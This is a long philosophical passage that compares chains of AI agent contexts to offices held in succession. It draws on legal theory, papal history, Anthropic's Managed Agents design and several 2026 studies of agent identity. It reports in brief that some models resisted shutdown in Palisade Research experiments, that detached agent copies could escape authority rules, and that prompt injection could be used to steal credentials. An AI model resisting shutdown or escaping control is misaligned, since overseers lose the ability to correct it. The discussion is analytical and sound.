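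Article VI of the Constitution makes the old debts as valid "under this Constitution, as under the Confederation". This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the Union continued, because a new Union could also have chosen to pay its predecessor's debts. Madison thought the clause only stated what was already true. He wrote that it would reassure foreign creditors who might have heard that changing a form of government had the "magical effect" of dissolving its obligations.

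#### Kelsen and Finnis on revolution

Hans Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) gives a theory of such breaks. For Kelsen, a revolution happens whenever a new legal order replaces an old one in a way the old one did not provide for, even without violence or a popular movement. By this definition the United States had a peaceful revolution in 1789. Old laws that people still follow are, strictly, new laws with the same content. The new order adopts them, much as some European countries adopted Roman law, and they get their legal force from the new order's basic norm. Kelsen allowed that the state might still be the same one, but only because international law treats it as the same while an effective government controls essentially the same territory.

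Courts have sometimes relied on Kelsen's theory. In 1958 Pakistan's Supreme Court cited it when it accepted a coup as the start of a new legal order, but the court rejected that reasoning in 1972.

In *Revolutions and Continuity of Law* (1973), the Australian legal philosopher John Finnis replied that a law, once validly made, stays valid until it expires or somebody repeals it under the rules in force at the time of the repeal. A coup that abolishes a parliament doesn't repeal the law of contract, so nobody has to adopt that law again. Finnis also thought that Kelsen's problem arises with lawful amendments as well as revolutions. An amendment also replaces one set of rules with another, and a list of today's rules doesn't show why they belong to the same system as yesterday's. He concluded that a legal system lasts because the society it belongs to lasts.

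Kelsen's theory defines exactly when a break occurs, but the definition is too broad. Suppose the town library society amends its charter by what it believes is a two-thirds vote, but the secretary has miscounted and the vote was one short. Nobody notices, and the members follow the amended charter for forty years. By Kelsen's definition, the society has had a revolution, and its rules now belong to a new order. It is more natural to say that the members' long acceptance has given the amendment a validity it lacked at first. The same might be true of the treasurer's forged page if the society had run its building on those terms for decades, but acceptance could at most make the family trustees now, and a court might well refuse to let the forger's family profit.

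Finnis's theory handles the miscount easily, and it suits 1789, when there was little doubt that Americans were the same society before and after. It is less useful when the society itself splits, as happened in Scotland in 1900, because the principle that the law follows the society doesn't help determine which part continued the old society.

### Deciding instead of finding out

Some of these questions may have no answer until somebody decides them. Derek Parfit argued this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had a rule about reconvening, that might settle whether this is the same club. If it had no such rule and the law didn't settle the matter, Parfit thought the question would be empty. We could know everything that had happened and still have no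 answer, so we could only choose how to describe it.

Jansen goes further and says that a group's decision can make it the same group as an earlier one. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795, returned in 1918, and lost its independence again from 1939 to 1945. Each time it returned, its territory, population and constitution were different. Jansen says that the later states were re-establishments of Poland "because the Polish say so", and that the Polish could have chosen to found a new state instead. After the Second World War, West Germany accepted the legal liabilities of the German Reich, while East Germany presented itself as a new state of workers and peasants. But Jansen says that two groups cannot both become the same earlier one, and that other people have to go along with the decision. They probably would not if someone announced the revival of an ancient kingdom and claimed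 its territory.

When an organization splits, more than one group can claim to decide for it. The 24 ministers and the majority each had an assembly that claimed to act for the Free Church, so saying that the group decides doesn't settle which group. Jansen has a better reply in the Polish case, since people could think of themselves as Poles throughout the nineteenth century without a Polish state. In the Scottish case, someone outside the church had to decide, and the judges didn't think they were free to choose. They argued about what the founders had said and what powers the Assembly had, and the dissenting judges thought the other judges had got it wrong.

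The papal case doesn't fit the idea for another reason. In 1417 the council could decide who would be pope from then on, but it could not change whether the cardinals had voted freely in 1378.

Parfit's description suits 1789 better. Everyone involved could read Article XIII and knew which states had ratified and when. Someone who says that the United States began again in 1789 can agree on every event with someone who says that it continued. They disagree about whether an organization must follow its own rules to remain the same organization. The Supreme Court's choice to speak of one Union gave Americans a settled way to talk about the question.

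A decision of this kind depends on who accepts it. Benedict XIII, the last Avignon pope, refused to resign and withdrew to a castle at Peñíscola, on the Spanish coast. He argued that if the elections of 1378 were doubtful, so was the appointment of every cardinal since. As the only living cardinal from before the Schism, he said, he alone had an undoubted right to elect a pope. By the old rules this was a serious argument. The council at Constance had created a new arrangement for its election, in which 30 delegates from its national groups voted alongside 23 cardinals. Nearly all of Europe accepted the man they chose, and Benedict died at Peñíscola in 1423, still calling himself pope.

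## The case for treating a chain of AI agent contexts as an office

Developers split long tasks across a chain of agent contexts because no single context can hold a whole task. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani writes that a 24-hour run is too long for any context that developers are planning. He quotes the AI company Anthropic, which compares such work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

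Like a new context in a chain of AI agents, a new bishop completely replaces his predecessor, but he takes over the old bishop's powers as well as his papers. The case for calling a chain an office is weak when someone only pastes yesterday's notes into a new chat, since a plumber can read the last plumber's notes without inheriting any position. The case is stronger when the chain's records and powers both exist outside the context currently doing the work.

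### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a service that runs Anthropic's Claude models on long tasks for customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from 2026, describes three parts that engineers can replace independently:

- The harness is the program that calls the model repeatedly and passes on its requests to use tools.
- The sandbox is a closed-off environment where the model runs code and edits files.
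- The session is a log of everything that has happened. It is append-only, meaning that the harness adds events at the end and never rewrites earlier ones.

Anthropic first put the harness, the log and the sandbox in one container, a package of software running on a server, so when the container failed, the session was lost. The company compares that container to a pet, an individual its owner must not lose. It wanted containers to be interchangeable, like cattle, so its engineers moved the harness and the log out and kept the container only as the sandbox.

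The harness now writes events to the log as it works. If the harness crashes, the system starts a new one with the session's identifier. The new harness fetches the log and resumes from the last event, so nothing inside the old one has to survive. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to the model as an error message, and the model can request a new sandbox.

When the model calls an outside service, its request goes to a proxy, an intermediary program, along with a token that belongs to the session. The proxy fetches the real password or key from a secure vault and makes the call, so the harness never handles the credentials. For code, the service uses the customer's access key to set up a copy of the repository (a project's files and their history) when it creates the sandbox. The model can then download and upload changes without seeing the key.

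Anthropic gives security as its reason for separating credentials from the code that the model writes. In the old design they were kept together, so an attacker who slipped malicious instructions into text the model read only had to get the model to look for the credentials. Although nobody was trying to create an office, access now goes with the session, so a new harness can use every service that the crashed one could without anyone authorizing it again.

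### The log and the summary

Developers often handle a full context with compaction, in which the model writes a summary and the harness removes the text that the summary replaces. Anthropic objects that this requires irreversible decisions about what to keep when it is hard to know what later work will need. The original text can be recovered only if someone has stored it.

In Managed Agents, the harness can summarize or trim what the model sees, but the log keeps the original events. The harness can fetch any stretch of them again, such as the few that led up to a particular action. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for building coding agents. The toolkit logs each compaction as an event and records which earlier events the model no longer sees.

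A summary is like a retiring judge's memo to her successor, and the log is like the court's file. A successor who has only the memo must rely on what the retiring judge chose to mention and how she described it. The difference matters if decisions are what hold an organization together, because a mistaken summary of a decision doesn't change what was decided.

A log can be wrong too. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) lists questions that remain even when a system logs everything, including whether the system recorded the model's output faithfully. Some designs try to control what can write to the log. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend their own software, only one component can add records, and the system computes everything the model sees from those records.

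### A coding task in five contexts

Suppose a developer at a public library asks an agent to move the library's loan records to a new database. She lets it upload changes to its own branch of the code, but only she can put them into the live system. The task takes five contexts and two models, A and B.

| Context | Model | How it starts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | From the developer's request | Writes a six-step plan, notices that the oldest loans use a different date format, finishes step 1 |
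| 2 | A | From a summary of context 1 | Finishes step 2, does step 3 and asks to upload it, and then the harness crashes |
| 3 | A | From the log, with a new harness | Checks whether the upload arrived, finishes step 4 |
| 4 | B | In a new session, from the branch, the plan and a copy of the old log | Finishes step 5 |
| 5 | B | From a summary of context 4 | Finishes step 6 and reports to the developer |

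The summary of context 1 leaves out the odd date format. When the model in context 3 finds loans that seem to be due in the wrong century, the harness can fetch the events from context 1 that explain the problem. With only the summary, the model would have to rediscover the format, or might change dates that were right.

The crash comes after the model's request to upload step 3 and before the result reaches the log. The new harness can't determine from the log whether the changes arrived, so context 3 checks the repository. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* points out that rebuilding a program's state from a log doesn't reverse what happened in the outside world. An upload is easy to check, but if context 2 had been emailing every borrower, context 3 might be unable to determine whether to send the message again.

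The task stays open throughout. *ESAA* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that write software, with separate events for tasks and attempts. One event opens an attempt at a task and links an agent to it. Another ends an attempt that has run out of time but leaves the task open. A new attempt at the same task can then begin, much as new members of the Merit Systems Protection Board took up petitions that had waited for years.

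Changing the model takes more work. According to Anthropic's *Sessions*, a reference page for developers, a session runs on a snapshot of the agent's definition taken when the session is created. After that, a customer can change only the agent's tools and its connections to outside services, so our developer has to open a second session for model B and authorize its access to the repository again.

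### What lasts on each account

On the view that there are only people with statuses, which here means occupants with statuses, nothing that does the work lasts from context 1 to context 5. Model A runs the first three contexts and might be called a single worker that lasts through them, but the same model is probably also answering thousands of strangers, so running on model A doesn't make a context part of this chain. Searle's formula gives a better criterion, because under it whichever context the harness is running counts as the developer's agent for the task.

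The perdurantist version of this view fits the chain better than it fits a court. A court could include only the part of each judge's life spent on the bench, whereas a context exists only while it does the job, so the sum of the five contexts includes all of each one. This still doesn't explain why these five belong together.

On the structural view, the task has a place for a developer who gives instructions and a place for whatever does the work, along with a sandbox and a repository. All five contexts fill the second place, and changing the model makes no difference unless that place requires model A, as the band Florence and the Machine may require Florence Welch. The crash is harder to explain on Ritchie's 2013 version, on which a group exists only while every place has an occupant, because the group would have stopped existing for the few seconds between harnesses. The structure also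 doesn't determine whether the second session continues the first, since any number of unrelated sessions could have the same structure.

On the view that rules make offices, the developer has created a position whose holder may upload to one branch, may not touch the live system and has to finish the database move. After the crash, the position is vacant until a new harness starts. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists a "rescheduling" status for a session that is retrying after a temporary error. It is less clear whether the same position continues when the developer opens a second session. If the position is tied to the session, she has created a second position with the same powers, like a legislature that closes one court and opens an identical one. If the position is that of her agent for the database move, she has only appointed a new holder.

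On the decision-history view, contexts 1 to 3 belong together because one log connects them. The crash, like the death of a judge, is not a decision, but in both cases there is a rule for what happens next. Whether context 4 belongs to the same series depends on what the developer did. If she told the new session to carry on with the work, passed on the log and stopped using the old session, she continued the series. If she told model B to start the move afresh and treat the old branch as background reading, she began a new one.

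The change of model therefore matters less than the change of session. If Anthropic let customers swap models mid-session, context 4 would count as an ordinary succession under every account except the simplest version of the first.

### The closest match

The best historical parallel for this chain is an abbot to whom a pope had delegated a lawsuit. The abbot is a closer match than a bishop because his commission covered one case and lapsed when he had decided it, whereas a bishopric has no end date. A papal letter addressed to "the abbot" applied to whichever abbot was in office. Similarly, Anthropic's proxy accepts a request based on its session, regardless of which harness sends it.

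The chain's powers are also a loan in Bodin's sense, because the library owns the repository and can withdraw access at any time. In one respect the arrangement separates office from holder better than human institutions do. Washington had to surrender his command, and English officials sold their posts for centuries. A context holds no credentials of its own, so it has none to return, keep or sell when it ends.

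The occupants are also easy to replace. Anthropic calls its harnesses stateless, meaning they store nothing themselves between calls, and it can start as many as it needs. A new judge, by contrast, brings opinions formed over her career and takes some of the court's unwritten habits with her when she retires.

A chain of agent contexts most strikingly resembles an organization in Ferrario and colleagues' model, where the founding state and the list of actions determine every later state. The OpenHands toolkit resumes a conversation by loading a base state from a file and replaying the events recorded since, a technique programmers call event sourcing. The model is an idealization for a court, since nobody could reconstruct a working court from its decisions alone, but OpenHands has to rebuild a conversation from its saved state and events after every interruption.

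*The Log is the Agent* (2026) goes further, making the log primary and deriving everything else from it. A change to the agent's own rules is an event like any other, so people can look up what the agent believed before the change. This matches Ferrario and colleagues' point that an organization can change even its rules for changing rules. But the title, taken literally, equates an agent with its record, as Ferraris equates social objects with recorded acts. Like the French archives on the royal succession, a log can't act by itself. It can't upload code, and it needs a harness to run the next step.

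L3M stores a record of each model call, tool use or outgoing message before it lets the action happen. The record is therefore a precondition for the action as well as evidence of it, which makes it more like a British company's register of members than the minutes of its directors' meetings.

All this shows that a successor can recover the position's state, but not that it will act as its predecessor would have. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* distinguishes whether a log yields the same state from whether a run takes the same path of model calls and actions. A different model may do different work from the same records. That alone doesn't count against treating the chain as an office, because a new judge may also decide a half-heard case differently from the old one.

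### A rule for who continues the agent

Anthropic's service resumes a session after a crash, but it leaves open whether the developer's second session continues the same agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes rules for deciding this. Zhao and Zhao argue that a common definition of an agent, a model plus a harness, identifies what is producing the behaviour now but not what must stay continuous for two runs at different times to be runs of one agent.

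They divide a running agent into parts that carry its continuity and parts that anyone may swap:

- Identity (I) is a record of the agent's name, relationships and values. Memory (M) includes its unfinished work. Body (B) is its code, prompts, tools and policies, with a version history. Together they form the persistent agent, P = (I, M, B).
- The model or other reasoner (R), the harness (H) and the host computer (D) form what it runs on, E = (R, H, D).
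- Chat accounts, email and other points of contact (S) are also replaceable.

The whole running system is P ▷ (E, S), where the triangle means that P runs on E and communicates through S. If somebody changes only E or S, the versions of the parts of P must satisfy three conditions:

- v_I(t+1) = v_I(t)
- v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1)
- v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)

The identity and body keep the same version unless a separate, authorized procedure changes them. The memory may grow but can't start again from nothing. An agent could therefore lose all its original contents, like Ferrario and colleagues' learned society, and still be the same agent.

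Matching contents are not enough, because software is easy to copy. If somebody copies the agent's files onto two servers, both copies have the same name, identifier and memories. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule about authority. At most one copy may act as the continuation, and each handover raises a number, which they call an epoch, so that cooperating programs reject work sent under an old number. The handover has six stages:

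1. The old copy stops accepting work, and the number goes up.
2. The system saves the agent's state, including unfinished tasks.
3. It checks the saved files and their history.
4. It connects the new model, computer or chat account.
5. It loads the saved state there.
6. It tests the result, takes up the new authority and resumes the same tasks.

If the move fails partway, the old copy may resume only after someone confirms that no new copy is active. Once the new copy is active, the old one stays locked out even if it reconnects. By default, people, not the agent, decide when to promote a successor and give it passwords. Zhao and Zhao also want the agent never to use the name of its model or computer in place of its own, as a fresh session might when asked who it is.

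Under these rules, the library developer could have made context 4 the undoubted successor of context 3 by carrying over the same identity record, memory and code, and locking the first session before she opened the second.

#### The tests

Zhao and Zhao implemented the design in software called Enoch. They moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from the messaging service Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, body version and 22 old task numbers did not change.

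In another study, agents started a small calculation on Codex, continued it on a system called Muse, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips worked on the first attempt. In a further trial, the researchers killed the Muse worker before it replied. A replacement finished the task from the saved state, and the software rejected a late reply that used the original worker's request code.

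This is fair evidence that the bookkeeping works for simple jobs. The tasks were sums that needed no tools, an operator supervised the Muse runs, and the researchers checked their own results. No test interrupted an agent while it was doing something irreversible, such as sending an email. Zhao and Zhao also distinguish the continuity they tested from similar behaviour, because they think an authorized successor may act differently from its predecessor and an unauthorized copy may answer every question about its identity correctly.

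The authority rule binds only copies whose surroundings enforce it, and Zhao and Zhao say that a detached copy with its own working passwords falls outside it. Such a copy could do more than Benedict XIII could at Peñíscola, where he still called himself pope but had hardly anyone left to obey him.

Zhao and Zhao say they use "identity" functionally and make no claim about metaphysical persistence. This doesn't weaken the comparison with an office, whose succession also depends on rules that people adopt.

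### The A-corp

Enoch's rules apply only where people install and respect its software. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, argues that the law should create a position that everybody has to recognize.

They begin with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI agent speed up his home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the programs has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one did it or how many agents there were.

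Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each action by an AI to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. They want both because even careful owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do, and punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody.

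A penalty has to reach the right target. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is content whenever either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat the pair as one agent and punish both.

#### How an A-corp would act

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A public register would list its owners and the public keys that outsiders can use to check its digital signature.

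The human owner would first give a secret master key to an AI manager. Whoever has this key can do anything the A-corp may lawfully do, including issuing limited permissions to other AIs. One copy of the manager might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank receiving a payment order would check the signature and the limits, but would not need to know whether the AI sending the order was the one it dealt with yesterday.

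An A-corp legally acts only with the certificate, and any such act is the A-corp's alone because its AIs have no legal identity of their own. The A-corp therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority.

The register provides thin identity because it links every signed act to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owner's liability to the value of the stake, but courts could go further in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

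Their argument for thick identity is more speculative. AIs need money and computing power to achieve any goal, and they would hold both through an A-corp. The manager would therefore share control only with AIs whose goals it trusted, and an A-corp that chose badly would lose its assets and close. They expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable aims. But A-corps don't exist yet, and the prediction assumes that AIs respond to legal penalties much as firms do. One advantage of the proposal is that the law could hold an A-corp responsible without first finding out what any AI wants.

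#### Survival without the original AIs

Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to continue after every AI that first ran it has gone, as an ordinary company outlasts its staff. They suggest this could also help with AIs that resist being switched off. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. It is unclear what counts as a model's survival, but the law determines whether an A-corp survives. If Anthropic shut down one copy of Claude and the A-corp kept its property and contracts, then legally nothing would have ended. Arbel and colleagues admit that a copy might still care about itself.

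An A-corp would own its property even while no AI was running it, which the corporation sole did not. It also differs from an office in how someone comes to be in charge. Ivo of Chartres held that nobody could gain a bishopric by force, so a man could occupy the bishop's palace without being bishop. But an AI that got the master key by deception could bind the A-corp completely, and the manager that had trusted it would have no legal remedy, because the law recognizes the key and not any rightful holder. Katz's bailiff is personally liable when he seizes the wrong person's goods, but an AI could not be, since it would have no legal personhood of its own.

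If an A-corp had done the library's database work, its survival would show who was responsible for steps 4 and 5, but not whether one continuing agent did both. It would be the same legal person in all five contexts, but it might have been running fifty other jobs at the same time. Similarly, a firm's survival doesn't show that it still has the same night watchman.

### Choosing to confer the status

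The case for either proposal rests largely on its usefulness. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, defend settling such questions this way in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, and they think the community can confer some without the others.

Their main precedent is the ship. Its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest and sell the ship itself, though nobody thinks it is conscious. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a search for the responsible human may find nobody. They argue that such a system needs an address, a stable name through which others can identify it, communicate with it and penalize it. An entry in a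 public register would provide this for everyone, while a session identifier works only inside one company's system.

Usefulness is a better reason to treat a chain of contexts as an office than to believe that the chain has a lasting mind, because on Searle's and Burazin's accounts offices exist through people's acceptance of them. Maitland applied a similar standard to the corporation sole when he complained that it did so little for the parson's land. An A-corp might do more, because if the move lost the library's loan records at step 5, the library could sue the A-corp that did the work even if context 4 and model B no longer existed.

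## The case against treating the chain as an office

The library's nightly backup program also has a login, a fixed job and a log, and it starts again after a crash, but nobody calls it an office. A sceptic can likewise describe the chain of contexts that moved the loan records as a program with stored data that its operator restarts when necessary. If that description is complete, "position" and "holder" are only figures of speech.

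### Acceptance beyond the operator

On Searle's theory, an office exists only because people accept it, and so far the developer alone has decided what the chain may do. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, make a related point about what keeps an agent the same over time. They argue that a human being has a body and a unified mind, and a corporation has reliable legal practices, but an agent built on a language model has nothing comparable. The model keeps no record between calls, its output varies by chance and can shift a great deal with a small change in the prompt's wording, and it receives everything as text. A memory store only gives the model more text to read. If two agents read overlapping stores, it is unclear whether there are two agents or two views of one system.

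The comparison with corporations also supports treating the chain as an office. Like a language model, a corporation has no body or unified mind, and it lasts because people adopted practices that make it last. Perrier and Bennett give good reasons to think that a language model can't supply its own continuity, but offices have never relied on their holders for that. Offices don't need predictable holders either. The cardinals who elected Urban VI in April 1378 were denouncing him by the summer.

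It is less clear how many people have to accept a position. A town library society can have a treasurer whom nobody outside the society has heard of. The developer, her colleagues and the company that hosts the repository all accept that whichever context the session is running may upload to one branch, and that may be enough people. But the society's members can hold the treasurer to the charter, as Hart's congregation can criticize a man who keeps his hat on. If the developer deletes the session halfway through step 4, nobody can complain that she has broken a rule, because she makes the rules and can change them whenever she likes.

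A pope could also withdraw an abbot's commission to hear a lawsuit, but while it lasted, the parties relied on it and could object if a stranger tried to hear their case. So it matters whether anyone besides the operator has claims that depend on the position.

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, recounts a case in which somebody did have a claim. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him to book at once and apply for the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. When he sought the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal didn't need the idea of an office to reach that result, which supports the sceptic's case.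 But a customer misinformed by a ticket clerk would also have claimed against the airline, not the clerk, so the ruling leaves open whether the chatbot filled a post.

Listing agents on a public register does not by itself create acceptance. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. It found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and the register does not distinguish these from live agents. Burazin would call the placeholders proposals for offices, like a legislature whose seats nobody has ever taken. The study also found widespread manipulation of reputations by operators posing as many independent users.

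Registration matters more when an operator loses something by abandoning a registered name. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic study of markets in which AI agents trade, misconduct can lead to exclusion, legal liability, loss of access or a high cost of re-entry. These consequences can give an agent some lasting identity even when nobody knows exactly who is behind it. If a new identity costs almost nothing, the operator can cheat, drop the old name and start again.

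### Whether a context can hold anything

Judge Adams was alive for decades before she joined the court, and she could have turned the seat down. The context that did step 3 did not exist until the harness started it, so there was no candidate to appoint, and it ended after doing its share of the work. One might conclude that the position never had a holder, and that "holder" is just a name for whatever the position is doing at the time.

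The holder of an office has to be something that could exist without the office, but it doesn't have to exist before taking office. John I of France was born in November 1316, five months after the death of his father, Louis X, and was king for all five days of his life. He would still have existed if the crown had gone to his older half-sister instead. A context could also have existed without its position, because Model A could have processed the same text on a test server with no access to the library's repository.

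It is harder to say what kind of thing the holder is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the things that people might be talking to when they talk to a language model:

- The model is the trained network. It does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. One conversation may pass from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single processor may handle many conversations at once.
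- A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances, possibly of different models, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favors the view that we talk to threads, which are virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation. If he is right, the chain might be one lasting worker rather than a post with successive holders. But a thread continues only if a later instance takes over from an earlier one. When the developer opens a new session for model B and gives it a copy of the old log, somebody still has to decide whether that counts as taking over.

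Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, denies that any individual lasts through a conversation with a language model. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs a separate run through the network, called a forward pass. Birch argues that successive passes share only the transcript and the model's weights, which is too little to make one lasting individual, and he calls the appearance of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". On this view, even a single context has no lasting holder.

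Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript passes from one token to the next. As the model processes each token, it stores vectors that encode what it has computed so far, and it uses them to process later tokens through a mechanism called attention. By their count, Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, uses 64,000 such links to earlier tokens when it processes the 101st token of a text. Some of the stored information works like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the stored plan, and it might end the line with "habit".

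The same model can nearly rebuild its stored vectors by rereading the transcript, as usually happens when a conversation moves to a new server. Beckmann and Butlin think this may leave a single virtual instance in place. By that reasoning, the crash in the library's task may not have produced a new holder. If the new harness gave model A the whole log, context 3 would have picked up context 2's internal state almost exactly, much as a judge resumes a hearing after fainting. A summary can't restore that state, because the text is different, and neither can a change to model B. The five contexts would then contain four holders. Counting threads would give a lower number, and Birch's view would give a vastly higher one. The rule that whatever the session is running may upload works however the holders are counted.

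None of this supplies anyone to blame. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) distinguishes the persistence of a persona, the apparent individual in a conversation, from the persistence of a process that could be liable for what the persona does. If context 3 wrongly changed a thousand due dates, it had ended before any borrower complained, whereas Katz's bailiff is still there to answer for seizing the wrong goods. The chain differs seriously from most offices in this respect, but not from all. John I could not answer for anything either, and his uncle Philip governed France in his name as regent. The developer or her employer can play the same role for the chain.

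Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes storing an agent's values, memories and procedures in separate files, so that losing one does not destroy the rest. He concedes that there is "no continuous experiencer between calls" and claims to preserve only consistent behaviour, values and knowledge. The lack of a continuous experiencer counts against a lasting mind but not against a lasting office, since an office such as a bishopric has no experiences.

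### The character underneath the position

Perhaps the model's trained character is what lasts through the chain, and the position is a role the model plays for a while. The best evidence for this is a failure in February 2026. Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had been answering "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt an agent to check whether it has anything to do. When its user greeted it on the messaging service Discord, the agent referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could send him messages there.

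Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first guessed that the repeated heartbeats had displaced Paul. He ran 46 tests, including a replay of the original conversation, and none failed. He then found that the software supplied Paul's description only when a session started. This description was part of the system prompt, the instructions that a harness places before the conversation and that developers train models to treat as especially authoritative. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The conversation history was intact, but the system prompt no longer included Paul's description.

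In the main experiment, Fraile Navarro gave agents 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then sent the original greeting. All 20 agents behaved normally when the software supplied Paul's description on every turn. When it supplied the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 agents failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third party. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely, and all 10 of these agents that received just one heartbeat failed. But when agents had a conversation with a person, full of details about Paul, before losing the description, none of 20 treated Paul as somebody else. Restoring the description at the greeting prevented the failure in all 10 sessions.

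Some failures did not show in ordinary conversation. Ten agents without the description all replied normally to a greeting that did not mention Paul by name, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly who they were. In other sessions, the conversation returned to normal after the user corrected the agent. When Fraile Navarro then asked, "Who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 agents without the description answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept it. He revised the scoring after coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both names, but his original scoring gave a similar gap (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

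These results fit the view that an assigned identity needs constant support while the trained one does not. But they come from one model on one harness, and the harness's developers have since changed it to resupply the description on every turn. The results also concern what agents call themselves, and a person can hold an office without knowing it. If an abbot lost his memory, the parties could show him the pope's letter and he could go on with the case. The system prompt serves the same purpose as the letter, and showing it again worked every time.

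But the duties lapsed along with the name, which matters more for an office. When the user tried to correct one agent, it classed the attempt as part of a conversation with Paul and "not for me". Nine of the 37 replies would never have reached the user, because the delivery software discarded messages that contained only a heartbeat acknowledgement. An abbot who permanently forgot his commission would leave the parties without a judge, even if the commission were still valid.

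The trained character, like the model, is active in too many places to be what unifies this chain. Beckmann and Butlin describe a "model-persona" view, on which a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that are active whenever a particular persona is. On this view, the same mind may have served the library in contexts 1 to 3 while also helping strangers with their tax returns. Medieval clergymen sometimes held several parishes at once, but the parishes remained separate. A shared character may explain why contexts behave alike, but it may not survive the change to model B, whereas the task does.

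#### What agents remember and what they express

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, built a benchmark that separates what an agent can recall about its identity from what it volunteers and how it acts. They wrote sixteen fictional identities, each a versioned document giving the agent's name, mission, values, immediate predecessor (its "parent") and rules for changing any of these. They put each document in a private file that the agent loaded at the start of every conversation, then ran 32 tests per identity on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which gave 1,536 responses.

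When asked for the parent by description, the agents named it in all 48 cases. When asked to say in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator, they named the parent in 1 case out of 48, and in 39 cases they mentioned the label of the software they were running in. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao replaced the general wording with a request for each item by name, and the number of self-descriptions that contained the name, the parent and the collaborator's form of address rose from 0 to 7.

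A judge who describes herself without mentioning her predecessor has still succeeded him, so this omission does little to weaken the comparison with an office. The tests of authorized change are more relevant. In these tests, an agent should adopt a new mission when a system message announces it, refuse the same change from an ordinary user, and return to the old mission when the system reverses the change. The three models scored 85, 62 and 89 percent on one set of identities, and 67, 52 and 73 percent on the other. The identities and the surrounding software were the same for each model, so these differences suggest that how well the position's rules hold depends partly on which model occupies it.

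The scores are rough, because a model did the grading. When another company's model graded half of the benchmark's answers, the overall average it gave was 12.5 points lower. The tests also can't show that an agent would check anyone's credentials, because authorized changes always came in one type of message and unauthorized ones in another. No agent in the benchmark moved from one model to another, so the results don't show how a position fares when its occupant changes.

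Correct answers about identity can also mislead. In the more theoretical *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent can keep giving a stable account of itself while the state that governs its behaviour drifts. For example, a context could describe the developer's limits perfectly and still try to change the live system.

### A stricter standard for being the same agent

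Natangelo proposes a test that no chain of this kind seems likely to pass. He asks whether a system remains the same interlocutor, or conversational partner, across time, and he requires five things together:

- Memory that gives priority to what matters. If a user mentions a food allergy in the first session, the system should take it into account when planning meals in the fifth, without a reminder.
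- Stable goals, so that accuracy does not give way when a user presses for agreement.
- Self-correction that lasts. If a user explains that an inherited condition rules out aspirin, the system should not go on to suggest an antibiotic that carries the same danger.
- A consistent voice and consistent positions, with any change announced and explained.
- A consistent role, so that an assistant that says it does not diagnose illness does not later prescribe drugs.

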